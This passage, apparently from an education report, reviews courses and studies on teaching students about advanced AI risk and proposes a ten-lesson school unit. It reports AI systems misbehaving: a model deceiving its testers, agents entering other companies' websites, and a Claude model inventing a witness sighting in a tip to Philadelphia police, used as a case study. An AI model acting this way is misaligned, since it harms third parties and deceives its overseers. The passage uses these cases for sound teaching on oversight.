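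The competences treat control mainly as a task for someone using a tool. In one activity, students pause at agreed points in a project to check what the AI has produced. In another, they watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. Both activities assume that the person can see what the system is doing and that it will accept correction. These assumptions are unsafe with a model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra. A student who has learned to check the work at agreed points might not think to ask what the model did in between, or whether its account of its work is true.

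One competence could even make this harder to discuss, because it teaches students that AI is a "non-human tool" and that they should describe it without human traits. This is sensible advice for a child who thinks a chatbot is a friend, but a teenager might conclude that a tool can't deceive anyone and dismiss the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra as a misconception. Teachers can avoid the problem by describing behaviour instead of feelings. For example, a class can say that a model gave its testers false information about what it had done, and discuss how to prevent this, without deciding whether the model wanted anything.

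The PISA draft goes further on misuse than the competences do. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues mention phishing scams, fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and malware, all of which AI makes easier to produce on a large scale. They mainly aim to help students avoid becoming victims. Their discussion of risks does not cover who should have access to a model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. They also say that the companies that run media platforms and AI systems have become more powerful, but they focus mainly on the companies' influence over what people read and believe. A government or company could also gain a lasting economic or military advantage from AI that others don't have.

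The competences cover public policy mainly through an activity on the environmental effects of data centres, where students look for policies that promote responsible development. Students could examine a safety committee in a similar exercise, but no competence requires them to ask who can overrule a company's decision.

Bias is a good starting point because it affects students now and a teacher can demonstrate it in a few minutes. In the summer session, students trained an image recogniser on pictures of pens and pencils. When the pictures were few and uneven, the program could become confident in wrong or doubtful answers. Teachers have no equally simple demonstration of a model that behaves differently when nobody is checking. Experts also disagree more about loss of control, and many teachers would feel unprepared to lead that discussion. Rubin, in *Survey*, reports that 4 in 10 American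 teachers say they have had no training on AI.

Parents may be more open to the subject than schools expect. In the September 2026 poll that Rubin describes, 85% supported teaching students about AI safety, though some were probably thinking of scams or harmful chatbot conversations rather than how companies test their models.

Existing lessons could still help with less familiar risks. A student who has learned to ask whom a hiring tool affects can ask the same about a new model. But RAICA students practise as designers, who can change their own projects. When a company decides whether to release a powerful model, nearly all of them will be outsiders, with less information than the company and no direct say in the decision. They would need to know what to ask the company to disclose and which institutions could require it to answer. None of these evaluations tested whether students could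 apply what they had learned to such a decision.

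## Courses on the risks of advanced AI

School lessons on AI ethics rarely cover how people could lose control of advanced AI. A few courses, mostly at universities, focus on this, but hardly anyone has tested what students learn from them. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and what to do about it, so teachers of these courses have to decide which conclusions, if any, students should reach. This difficulty seldom arises in lessons on biased hiring tools.

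### Seven Wednesdays in Japan

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe one such course in *Beyond Prompting*. They developed it for master's and doctoral students at a private science and engineering university in Japan, and exchange students could also join. In 2024, 35 students met for three and a half hours on seven Wednesday mornings.

The first two weeks covered how machine learning works, why a program that does well on its training data can fail on new cases, and how models produce text and images. The next four weeks dealt mainly with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Students learned two ways this can fail. In a failure of outer alignment, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, a customer service model rewarded for short conversations might learn to cut people off. In a failure of inner alignment, the reward is right but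 the model learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Students also heard a talk on corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, and spent part of the sixth week on governance.

A typical session had about 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks and an hour of work in fixed groups of five or six. The groups then gave short presentations and questioned one another. Students did not write code, because their technical backgrounds varied widely.

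For the final project, which counted for half the mark, each team chose a topic and planned how to study its risks. The plan had to state whom the risk could harm, how to test for it, what result would count as success and why the proposed remedy was suitable. Suppose a team worried that a hospital's AI assistant might follow instructions hidden in a patient's email. The students could write fifty such emails, decide in advance how many the assistant could follow and still pass, and propose that a nurse approve every reply. One team's project later became a peer-reviewed paper at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

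Nineteen of the 35 students answered a voluntary survey at the end. Sixteen of them (84%, but only 46% of the class) said they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. The answers on machine learning basics and the uses of AI split the same way, with sixteen positive, one neutral and two "not at all". Tan and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that teaching capabilities and safety together helped. It is at least as likely that students were rating the course as a whole.

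The course had no test at the start, and nobody scored the final reports blind against common criteria. Tan and colleagues plan to test students before and after the course and to score the reports this way. The reports would be better evidence than the tests because they contain students' reasoning.

### Philosophy courses and school materials

One fifteen-week course taught by philosophers, first planned for autumn 2023 and open to students of many subjects, began with three weeks on how AI works. Students then discussed what is at stake, whether a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, whether machines could be conscious and what people owe to future generations. Technical alignment and regulation came only in the last two weeks. Such a course gives students more practice reasoning about values than the Japanese course does, but less practice testing a system.

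When the lecturer published the syllabus, a commenter objected that nearly all the required reading came from writers with a similar outlook. Students might then be unable to tell accepted facts from views that other academics would find absurd. Others suggested adding work by well-known sceptics, though some thought few sceptics had written anything of similar depth. A lecturer could still assign the best available criticism and let students judge its quality.

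Some material for secondary schools also covers advanced AI. DebateUS's *Teaching AI* (2026) is a set of thirteen modules for high school teachers that ends with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The module on long-term forecasts teaches four definitions of artificial general intelligence and five questions to ask about any predicted date, but it includes no specific forecast. In the module on agents, students learn that a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake in a 200-step task. The chance of a perfect run is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. Many agents can notice and repair their own mistakes, which the calculation leaves out and a good class might discuss. DebateUS reports no evaluation of the modules.

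Michaelsen (2025), in *Lesson Plan*, offers a shorter option. Students read a newspaper article in which experts urge AI companies to calculate the probability that their systems will escape human control. The experts base their proposal on the calculation scientists made before the first nuclear test in 1945 of whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Students discuss whether such a calculation is possible for AI, then write an essay with at least one counterargument. The discussion questions are fair to both sides, but two of the three additional sources cover the same proposal or the work of its best-known supporter. One essay question is whether the fear of losing control is justified or a barrier to innovation, although it could be both.

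High school debaters have argued over whether developing artificial general intelligence is immoral, and the University of Utah prepared a guide to the topic. Debating makes students argue for views they may not hold, which protects them from a teacher's opinion. But debaters are trying to win, so they get little practice saying how likely something is.

### A public event that changed people's estimates

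The best data on how quickly opinions about AI risk can change come from a public event rather than a course. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better at interpreting human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

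Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The table shows how the change depended on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments:

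| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, estimates were similar at every level of familiarity. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answer, so this explanation is a guess.

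People's average confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the largest increase (0.80) among those who had heard only a little. Those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. But a one-sided presentation would produce the same pattern, and someone who has just learned that experts disagree might reasonably become less sure.

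This audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already far above that of AI researchers before it began. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a similar question that did not assume companies proceed unimpeded. The event had no comparison group or later survey, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

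In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. If three minutes of reading can do this, a course that raises students' estimates of these risks has not necessarily taught them much.

### What would show better reasoning

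Whether a changed estimate is reasonable depends on the evidence that changed it. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns something that is twice as likely to be true if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds should double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she jumps to 60%, she has moved in the right direction but too far, because that change would require evidence more than thirteen times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A classmate who already knew the fact shouldn't change his estimate.

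Nobody can state the strength of the evidence about AI catastrophe that precisely, so a teacher can't mark a student's estimate as right or wrong. A teacher can still check whether students respond to the quality of an argument. If half a class reads a sound argument for a conclusion and the other half reads a flawed argument for the same conclusion, students who reason well should be moved more by the sound one. They should also be able to state the best argument against their own view and name a finding that would change their mind. A student at the Harvard event, for example, might have pointed out that the question assumed companies would proceed unimpeded, and that her answer would be lower if governments intervened. The event's surveys could not measure any of these skills.

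### What students already worry about

Students already worry about AI before they take these courses. In *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025) gave 163 students at a Finnish upper secondary school a list of 14 concerns and asked which they shared. The most common were that AI is inaccurate or biased, that students use it to cheat, and that it makes them learn less and think less critically and creatively. Students who rated their AI skills lower had more concerns, especially about their learning. But the list covered only risks of using AI in schoolwork, so students could not report a fear of catastrophe.

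Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students between November 2024 and February 2025. Most were graduate students in computing or data science at an American university. The students rated their concern about twelve named risks from 1 to 5, then rated the risk of ten AI applications described without naming any risk. Concern about privacy averaged 3.98, but the average risk rating for a home assistant that learns its users' habits was 3.14. For social inequality, the corresponding figures were 3.55 and 2.43. Students in computing and data science worried more about the named risks than students in other fields did, but were also more willing to use the applications.

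Yu and colleagues conclude that students who know about risks in the abstract often fail to recognise them in practice. This is plausible, and would be a problem of moral sensitivity. But a home assistant may threaten privacy less than everything the word "privacy" brings to mind. Students also gave each application a single risk score, so the survey can't show which risks they noticed. Asking them to list the risks would have been a better test.

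Neither survey asked about losing control of AI, and both took place before the alarming news of autumn 2026. By then the subject had reached families. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read warnings of human extinction on her phone just after dropping her children off at school. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*, published on October 1, lists whether people should fear AI among the questions students and teachers were raising. If teachers avoid the subject, students are left to learn about it from their phones.

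### When a teacher may teach a conclusion

In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Michael Hand, a philosopher of education at the University of Birmingham, offers a rule for when teachers should aim to persuade students of a moral view. He calls a moral standard justified if there is decisively good reason to accept it, as with keeping promises, unjustified if there is decisively good reason to reject it, and controversial if the arguments are inconclusive. Under his rule, teachers should use directive teaching for justified and unjustified standards, which means aiming to persuade students to accept or reject them. For controversial standards, they should help students understand the arguments and form their own views. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, explains that Hand applies the same rule to scientific, political and religious claims.

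Teachers can be directive without lecturing. Hand compares directive teaching to the way a maths teacher who knows the answer guides pupils towards it without telling them. He defines indoctrination as getting people to believe something on a basis other than relevant evidence and argument. By that definition, a teacher who persuades students of a well-established claim by showing them the evidence is not indoctrinating them.

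A course on AI risk might cover the claim that AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions. This claim passes Hand's test. OpenAI said this about its own unreleased model, even though it had a commercial reason to praise it, and its agents broke into another company's platform. A teacher should present the claim as a fact, preferably by letting students find it in the original statements. How often this happens differs between models.

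The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to classify because "could" is vague. If it means that many experts consider the danger serious, this is a matter of record. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A teacher can present this directively, along with the fact that other experts think such fears are exaggerated. If "could" means that a catastrophe is likely, the claim is controversial. Half the researchers in the 2023 survey put the probability at 5% or less, but the mean was over 15% because some gave much larger figures.

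Whether companies should pause the development of advanced AI is controversial even if the danger is real, because the answer also depends on whether rival countries would stop, what research would achieve in the meantime and how much harm would come from delaying benefits such as new medicines. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% may favour a pause because the loss would be so great, while someone who thinks it is 50% may oppose one because they expect the most careless developers to ignore it. Students should therefore learn the arguments on both sides, and teachers should not mark an essay down for its conclusion.

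### The case for neutrality

Many advocates of classroom philosophy want teachers to stay neutral on such questions. Matthew Lipman, who created Philosophy for Children, and his colleagues warned that teachers who keep giving their own opinions may indoctrinate students, or at least discourage them from speaking. Hand replies that a teacher who treats a settled question as open deceives students. For example, a neutral teacher might ask the class to vote on whether any AI model has ever deceived its testers, as though the evidence were evenly balanced.

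A more practical objection to directive teaching is that teachers can wrongly think a question is settled. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* makes this objection while accepting that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone. Informed people disagree about which questions are settled. Hand lists the rule against eating meat as controversial, while Schwitzgebel and his colleagues chose factory-farmed meat for their lessons partly because most philosophers who write about it agree. In AI, expert opinion can also go out of date. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. A teacher who had presented that forecast as settled would have misled the class.

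Tillson accepts Hand's rule only for what he calls momentous propositions, on which being wrong could do great harm. His example is the link between smoking and cancer, which anyone who knows about it has a duty to pass on. Because this duty applies only to what is known, it doesn't require schools to teach that AI will probably cause human extinction, even if extinction is more momentous than cancer. The high stakes are a good reason to teach the subject, but they don't justify teaching an uncertain forecast as fact.

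Tillson also thinks Hand pays too much attention to what teachers intend. A teacher who means to be neutral can still nod at one student, raise an eyebrow at another and say "we believe" when she means "I believe". Other philosophers favour "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers state their view and reasons but invite disagreement. This might suit a university seminar on whether to pause AI development, where students can argue back, but it seems riskier in a school, where the teacher gives the marks. These philosophers did not test which approach produces better reasoning, so for now the choice has to rest on argument.

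### Fear and hopelessness

Even a teacher who follows Hand's rule can leave students in despair. *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that students could go on strike to demand a pause in AI development. Jurkovic argues that AI might kill them or automate every job, and asks what the purpose of an education would be in either case. A 16-year-old who finds this convincing might stop studying, which would be a serious mistake if the forecast is wrong. Jurkovic does advise students to consider the effect on their education and talk to their parents before striking.

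There is almost no evidence on how lessons about advanced AI affect students' mood. After the Harvard event, the typical respondent thought that extinction or permanent disempowerment was more likely than not if AI development went unimpeded, but nobody asked respondents how they felt about it. The final DebateUS module includes sensible but untested advice on handling students' anxiety.

Climate education is the closest comparison, because teachers there also describe a danger that students can't remove by themselves. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show whether lessons cause or relieve this worry. Ojala (2012), in *Hope and climate change*, studied Swedish teenagers and young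 adults. Those whose hope came from trust in their own and other people's efforts did more for the environment, while those whose hope came from playing down the problem did less. These are associations, and people who are already active may find it easier to be hopeful.

If the same is true of AI, teachers can show students what researchers, regulators and outside evaluators are doing and where their work has made a difference, such as the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. They should not tell students that everything will be fine, because that would also teach a controversial claim as fact. Students also need something they can do themselves, which is harder to find than in climate education, where a student can take the bus. Writing to a legislator about a bill on AI testing might help, as long as students choose which side to support.

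### Who supplies the lessons

Many teachers know little about advanced AI and will use materials written by others, some of whom want students to reach a particular conclusion. A lesson on superintelligence from Share My Lesson (2020) sends students to the website of the Future of Life Institute, which later organised an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Wilson presents his results as evidence that campaigners can influence public opinion.

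AI companies have an interest in the lessons too. Stanford (2025) announced a ready-made high school curriculum that includes Google's AI Essentials course. OpenAI's published proposals for teaching teenagers about AI describe a future of "world-class AI tutors" in schools. In *Asking Students to Use AI Responsibly When The Adults Aren't*, Lutz Fernandez criticises the American Federation of Teachers for accepting money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a $23 million training centre. In her view, the centre's purpose is to encourage teachers to use the companies' products.

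Neither kind of funding amounts to indoctrination by Hand's definition, since a company or campaign can provide accurate evidence and sound arguments. But accurate lessons can still mislead by leaving things out. A company could teach students to check a chatbot's answers and protect their passwords without mentioning who can stop it from releasing a dangerous model. A campaign group could describe every known case of a model deceiving its testers but leave out the tests that found no deception. Tillson points out that Hand's rule covers how to teach a claim once it is in the curriculum, not which claims belong there. Teachers therefore have to check for omissions themselves. They can look up who paid for a lesson, compare it with one from a supplier with opposite interests, and have students find what each leaves out.

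## Designing and testing a course on AI risk

No trial has tested a course on AI risk for lasting effects, so course designers have to borrow from other subjects. The table compares the best-documented cases.

| Programme | Teaching time | Method | Effect at the end | Delay | Effect then | Transfer tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims, East African secondary schools | About 7 hours in a term | Nine concepts, class discussion | 0.94 SD | 1 year | 0.71 SD | Partly, on claims from daily life |
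| Health claims, Ugandan primary schools | About 12 hours in a term | Twelve concepts, comic book, exercises | 49.8 points in pass rate | 1 year | 39.5 points | Slightly, on one untaught concept |
| Media literacy, Bihar | 6 hours over 14 weeks | Questions to ask, role play, homework | 0.32 SD | 4 months | 0.26 SD | Yes, on political claims (0.31 SD) |
| CTRL-F, Canada | About 7 hours | Practice in lateral reading | Use rose from 11% to 59% | 6 weeks | No loss, but no untaught group | No |
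| Lateral reading, Lincoln | 6 hours over 3 months | Live source checks | About 2 points on a 14-point scale | None | Unknown | No |
| Dilemma discussion, many studies | Hours to a year | Argument in groups | About 0.31 SD | Seldom any | Mostly unknown | No |
| Meat ethics, Riverside | A reading and 50 minutes | Discussion | 0.35 SD in opinion | Several weeks | Less meat bought | Yes, on purchases |
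| Philosophy for Children, larger English trial | Two years | Discussion of pupils' questions | None in reading or maths | None | Unknown | Only reading and maths |
| Single lesson, Gaya | Up to 1 hour | Demonstration at home | Not measured | 2 weeks | None detected | No |
| Bad News game, adults | 15 minutes | Playing a manipulator | 0.78 SD | 29 days | None clear | No |
| Bad News game, Swedish school | 30 minutes | Game and discussion | Not measured | 3 months | None detected | No |

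The health lessons in East Africa and the course in Bihar kept most of their effect for at least four months. Each took 6 to 12 hours over about a term. Teachers had training and ready-made materials, and returned to the same few ideas with new examples. The students also started with a lot to learn.

The three programmes were otherwise quite different. In Bihar, specially selected instructors taught volunteers after school, while in East Africa ordinary teachers taught whole classes during school hours. Probably none of these features is essential, though each may have helped.

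*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) attributes success in South Asia to "dose and source", meaning enough teaching from people the audience trusts. That fits the contrast between Amar and colleagues' months-long course and Badrinathan's single hour in the same state. But the five text messages in Kenya still had an effect weeks later, while the Swedish subject lessons, spread over three months, had no measurable effect.

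The comparison is only suggestive. Nobody randomly assigned schools to a long or a short version of the same course, and the eleven programmes differ in age group, country, subject and test, so the results could support many theories. The largest effect in the table comes from a test that the programme's own researchers wrote. Even with 87 randomised trials, Watts and colleagues could not find features that reliably predicted lasting effects. The lasting results mostly concern claims that experts can mark as true or false. The evidence that improvements in reasoning about values last for a year is much thinner, and rests largely on Moshe Blatt's classes.

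### What to borrow

A course on AI risk should teach a few ideas explicitly. Many East African students failed the test after ten lessons on nine concepts, so six is safer. Teachers should name each idea and return to it, because a single definition is easy to misunderstand, as the RAICA quiz on stakeholders showed. The Bihar students could use ideas they could not define, so teachers should judge students by how they apply the ideas to a case.

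Ten hours of teaching cost a school the same over two days or ten weeks. The Bihar course is the best reason to spread the hours over ten weeks, since its students could try out the ideas at home between sessions.

Discussion should follow the pattern of the dilemma lessons, in which students write down an answer before hearing anyone else's and again at the end. The course should also use other methods. The Philosophy Foundation's small study supports adding direct teaching of critical thinking, and the evidence from research integrity training supports adding practice such as role play.

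A workshop of two or three days gave most of the East African teachers a lasting grasp of the material. A workshop on AI risk should include practice in leading discussions, since many of the Australian ethics volunteers struggled with that. Training two teachers per school would also be wise. Some schools in the larger English philosophy trial never started, partly because senior staff had left.

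Students also need practice on cases the teacher has not explained. In East Africa, far more students passed the multiple-choice test than could judge a claim they had come across themselves. Each lesson from the third week on could therefore end with ten minutes on an unfamiliar case.

The main evidence for refreshers comes from the experiments with prebunking videos, in which a new clip that repeated the content worked better than a second viewing of the original. A second round of the Bad News game didn't clearly help. In two 20-minute refreshers, about three and seven months after the course, students could recall the six ideas and apply them to a recent event. No school trial described here has tested refreshers over a full year.

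### Ideas that last and facts that date

A student who takes the course at 16 may first vote on AI policy at 18 and serve on a hospital board at 50. The names of today's models will be useless to her by then, and perhaps by the end of the school year. OpenAI was already rewriting the April 2025 version of its safety rules in August 2026. The six ideas below don't depend on any particular model:

| Idea | Question to ask of any system | Example to replace when it dates |
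|---|---|---|
| Systems affect people who never chose them | Who is affected, and who had no say? | People who receive messages from someone else's AI assistant |
| Instructions leave gaps | What did its makers ask for, and what did they want? | A rule against "destructive" actions that did not mention forms |
| A test covers only some situations | What did the testers leave out? | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra |
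| Evidence comes from someone | Who found this out, and who else could check? | A company's report on its own model |
| Chance and harm count together | How likely is it, how bad, and how sure can anyone be? | The 2023 survey of AI researchers |
| A check needs someone who can notice, decide and stop | Who could have stopped this, and would they have? | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

The ideas belong in the students' book, and the examples belong on dated single sheets that someone has to rewrite every term. That person's salary is part of the cost of the course, and if a school system won't pay it, the examples will soon be out of date.

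Students still need some facts to check claims well, and the most useful ones change slowly. For example, models learn from examples and feedback instead of following rules a programmer wrote line by line. An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by filling in a web page. Most of what the public knows about a new model comes from the company that built it, although some outside organisations also test models.

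### Ten lessons

The unit below has ten lessons of 60 minutes, one a week, for students aged about 15 to 18.

| Lesson | Question | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whom does it affect? | Read about a bus company that lets an AI system plan its routes, with no hint of a problem, and list everyone it affects |
| 2 | What did its makers ask for? | Write instructions for a classmate who plays an AI agent and follows them literally |
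| 3 | What can a test show? | Compare two test reports on an invented assistant, one of which omits the riskiest tasks |
| 4 | Who found this out? | Trace several news articles about one event back to the original sources |
| 5 | How likely, and how bad? | Revise an estimate after weak and strong evidence, and read experts who disagree |
| 6 | Who could stop it? | Draw a chart of who can notice, decide and stop when a company releases a model |
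| 7 | What went wrong in Philadelphia? | Apply the ideas to a real incident |
| 8 | What would you say to your manager? | Play an engineer who has found a fault and a manager who wants to launch |
| 9 | Should the law require outside approval before a release? | Argue an assigned side, then write their own view and the best objection to it |
| 10 | Does it work on a new subject? | Work alone on a maker of self-driving lorries, then compare answers |

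The first lesson gives no hint of the ethical problem, so that students have to notice it themselves. In the sixth, students finish their chart before they see any company's published rules, so that they don't copy the rules.

A recent agreement would also suit the sixth lesson. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the heads of leading technology companies met President Trump in September 2026 and signed an agreement to police themselves, which he called a "constitution" and "morally binding". Students can ask who would notice if a company broke it, and what would happen next.

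Lesson 9 deals with a controversial question, so the teacher should not steer students towards an answer. Lesson 7 is based on undisputed events, so the teacher can teach the facts as settled while leaving open what ought to follow from them.

### The seventh lesson: a false tip to the police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited randomly selected web pages, made up example tasks for them and carried the tasks out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. At 11:27 p.m. the model sent a message saying that it might have information and had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the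 model left the name and contact fields empty, although its message asked the police to get in touch.

**Who was affected? (12 minutes)** The teacher hands out a half-page account of that night, which ends with the message in the website's spam folder. Each student lists the people affected before anyone speaks. Some will probably write "nobody", since no detective read the tip. The teacher then reads part of the police statement, which describes such cases as involving "real victims, grieving families and investigators" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), and asks whether anyone wants to add to their list.

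The murder victim's family is the obvious addition. The police did not disclose which case it was, so any family with a case on the site might wonder whether the tip concerned their relative. A detective could have spent days on the tip, and an innocent person who was often on that street could have become a suspect. A good student may also think of genuine witnesses who leave their names off the form out of fear, and whose messages could end up in spam if the police tighten their filters.

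**What evidence exists? (15 minutes)** Groups get the claims below on cards, without the second column, and sort them by who could have checked them.

| Claim | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| A false tip reached the site on July 18 | Anthropic and the police, who found it in their records |
| It went to spam and no investigator saw it | The police |
| The model's instructions did not rule out sending forms | Anthropic only |
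| The model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone | Anthropic only, as its interpretation |
| Incidents of this kind had minimal real-world impact | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic told the police on October 7 | The police, but Anthropic gives October 8 |

Nearly everything in the dozens of news articles about the incident comes from two documents, the police statement and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Students who did the fourth lesson should be able to work this out. They should also notice that Anthropic had reasons to describe the incident mildly but still published an account with embarrassing admissions.

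Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it had found, how many test records it had reviewed, or what share of test runs involved such incidents. A class can therefore accept that this tip was false and still not know how many similar incidents there were.

**Which check failed? (15 minutes)** Students usually blame the instructions first. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but the list did not cover ordinary forms. One student might propose adding "never submit forms", and another might reply that next time the problem could be an uploaded file or a phone call. The teacher then asks which safeguard would have worked even if nobody at Anthropic had thought of forms. Someone may suggest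 running the test on copies of web pages, so that nothing the model sends reaches a real site.

The class then turns to how long the tip went unnoticed. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police learned of it nine days later. According to Rijo, the company had started reviewing old test records in July, but it began with cybersecurity tests and widened the search later. Nobody was watching this kind of test as it ran. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", but students who separate the two stages will see that most of the delay was in detection.

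The only safeguard that worked was the police's spam filter. Officials haven't explained why it caught the message, so nobody can count on it to catch the next one.

Students may also quote Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours it reported were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't fit this case well, because the model doesn't seem to have faced a restriction it needed to work around. The teacher can ask the class to find the word "most" in Anthropic's explanation, which allows for exceptions like this one.

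**What oversight would have caught it? (12 minutes)** Each group proposes one arrangement and says what it would have prevented and what its drawbacks would be. Having a person approve every form would have stopped the tip, but no company could staff that for many thousands of test runs. A program that blocks all forms is cheap, but it would make the tests less like real use. A law requiring companies to report an incident within three days of finding it would have saved the police about six days, but not the other 72.

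Anthropic has since cut live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that new monitoring works, and has built software that blocked every case the company described. Students who remember the third lesson should ask how that software would handle cases nobody has described yet. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who praised the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. An outside reviewer with access to the test records might have found the tip sooner, but only if someone had asked for reviews of low-risk tests as well as dangerous ones.

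Each student spends six minutes writing alone about whether AI companies should be allowed to test models on other people's websites. They give a reason for their answer, the best objection to it and one fact that would change their mind.

At the end of class, the teacher repeats that the model invented the sighting, so that nobody remembers the false tip as a real one. For homework, students explain the case to someone at home. The lesson also needs a warning at the start. Some students will have lost someone to violence, and in Philadelphia a student might know a family on the site, so the teacher should have another incident ready.

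### What changes for future engineers

University students in computing and engineering can do the same ten lessons, but they should spend less time on what outsiders could ask and more on what they would do themselves. Using the Philadelphia incident, one team could write the instructions and technical limits for an agent that browses the web, and a second team could look for an action the first team overlooked. Both teams could then decide which events should raise an alarm during the test. Finally, each student could draft the message to the police, stating what the company knows, what it doesn't know yet and whom to call.

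Engineers will also need to learn rules that the school version leaves out, such as how to report a fault and how the law protects employees who do. Rules are easy to teach and test, so evaluators should score knowledge of them separately from judgement. Otherwise a large gain in knowledge could hide a small gain in judgement, as it may have done in the reviews of ethics training.

The eighth lesson is worth two sessions here, with students swapping roles in the second, because a student who has played the manager knows which arguments are hard to resist. Departments without room for ten hours could spread the lessons over several courses, though the reviews found smaller effects for teaching embedded in other courses than for separate ones.

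### A test with no right conclusion

The test should present cases that no lesson has covered, and it should reward reasoning rather than opinion. Students would have 40 minutes to work on two one-page cases, under supervision and without AI tools. One case would be similar to those in the lessons, such as an incident mentioned in Fortune in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The other would be less similar, such as a case about a drug company that tests its own product. In at least one case, the evidence should support the company, so that students who distrust everything lose points.

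Raters would give each answer up to three points on each of five criteria:

| Criterion | What earns three points |
|---|---|
| People affected | Includes people outside the organisation and says how the case affects them |
| Evidence | Separates what others have confirmed from what only one party claims, and names a gap |
| Reasons | Connects the conclusion to the facts of the case and to a stated value |
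| Other side | Gives an objection that an opponent would recognise as a good one, and answers it |
| Oversight | Names who could notice, decide and stop, and one way the arrangement could fail |

Suppose the case concerns Google's Gemini model. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test in May, Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies, and that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company. Google says the model stopped each time. Students have to decide whether the law should make companies publish such incidents within a month.

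One student says yes. She names the three companies and their customers, notes that only Google has said the model stopped, and accepts that early publication could help attackers. She would let a regulator delay publication until the companies had changed their passwords, though a weak regulator might always agree to a delay. A second student says no. He names the same people and the same gap in the evidence, but thinks that companies would test less thoroughly if every failure made the news. He wants companies to report failures confidentially to a regulator and admits that the public would then have to trust it. Both should get close to 15 points. A student who writes only that Google can't be trusted, or only that no harm was done, should get one or two.

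Raters' political opinions may affect their scores, so researchers should test for this before the trial. They could write twenty pairs of answers, matched in quality but opposite in conclusion, and see whether the two sides get different average scores. Raters should not know which school an answer came from or when the student wrote it. People who did not design the course should write the cases. Half of the students should get one pair of cases at the end of the course and the other pair a year later, and the rest should get them in the reverse order, so that a harder pair is not mistaken for forgetting.

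Researchers should also record how many students reach each conclusion and measure students' political attitudes before and after the course. If the course raised scores but also moved nearly everyone to the same side of an open question, it would have pushed students toward a conclusion rather than only teaching them to reason.

### How many schools a trial needs

The trial would randomly assign half of the schools to the unit and half to ten lessons on something unrelated, such as personal finance, much as the Bihar trial used English lessons. The schools in the second group would get the unit after the final test. If researchers test one class in each school, the total number of schools they need is

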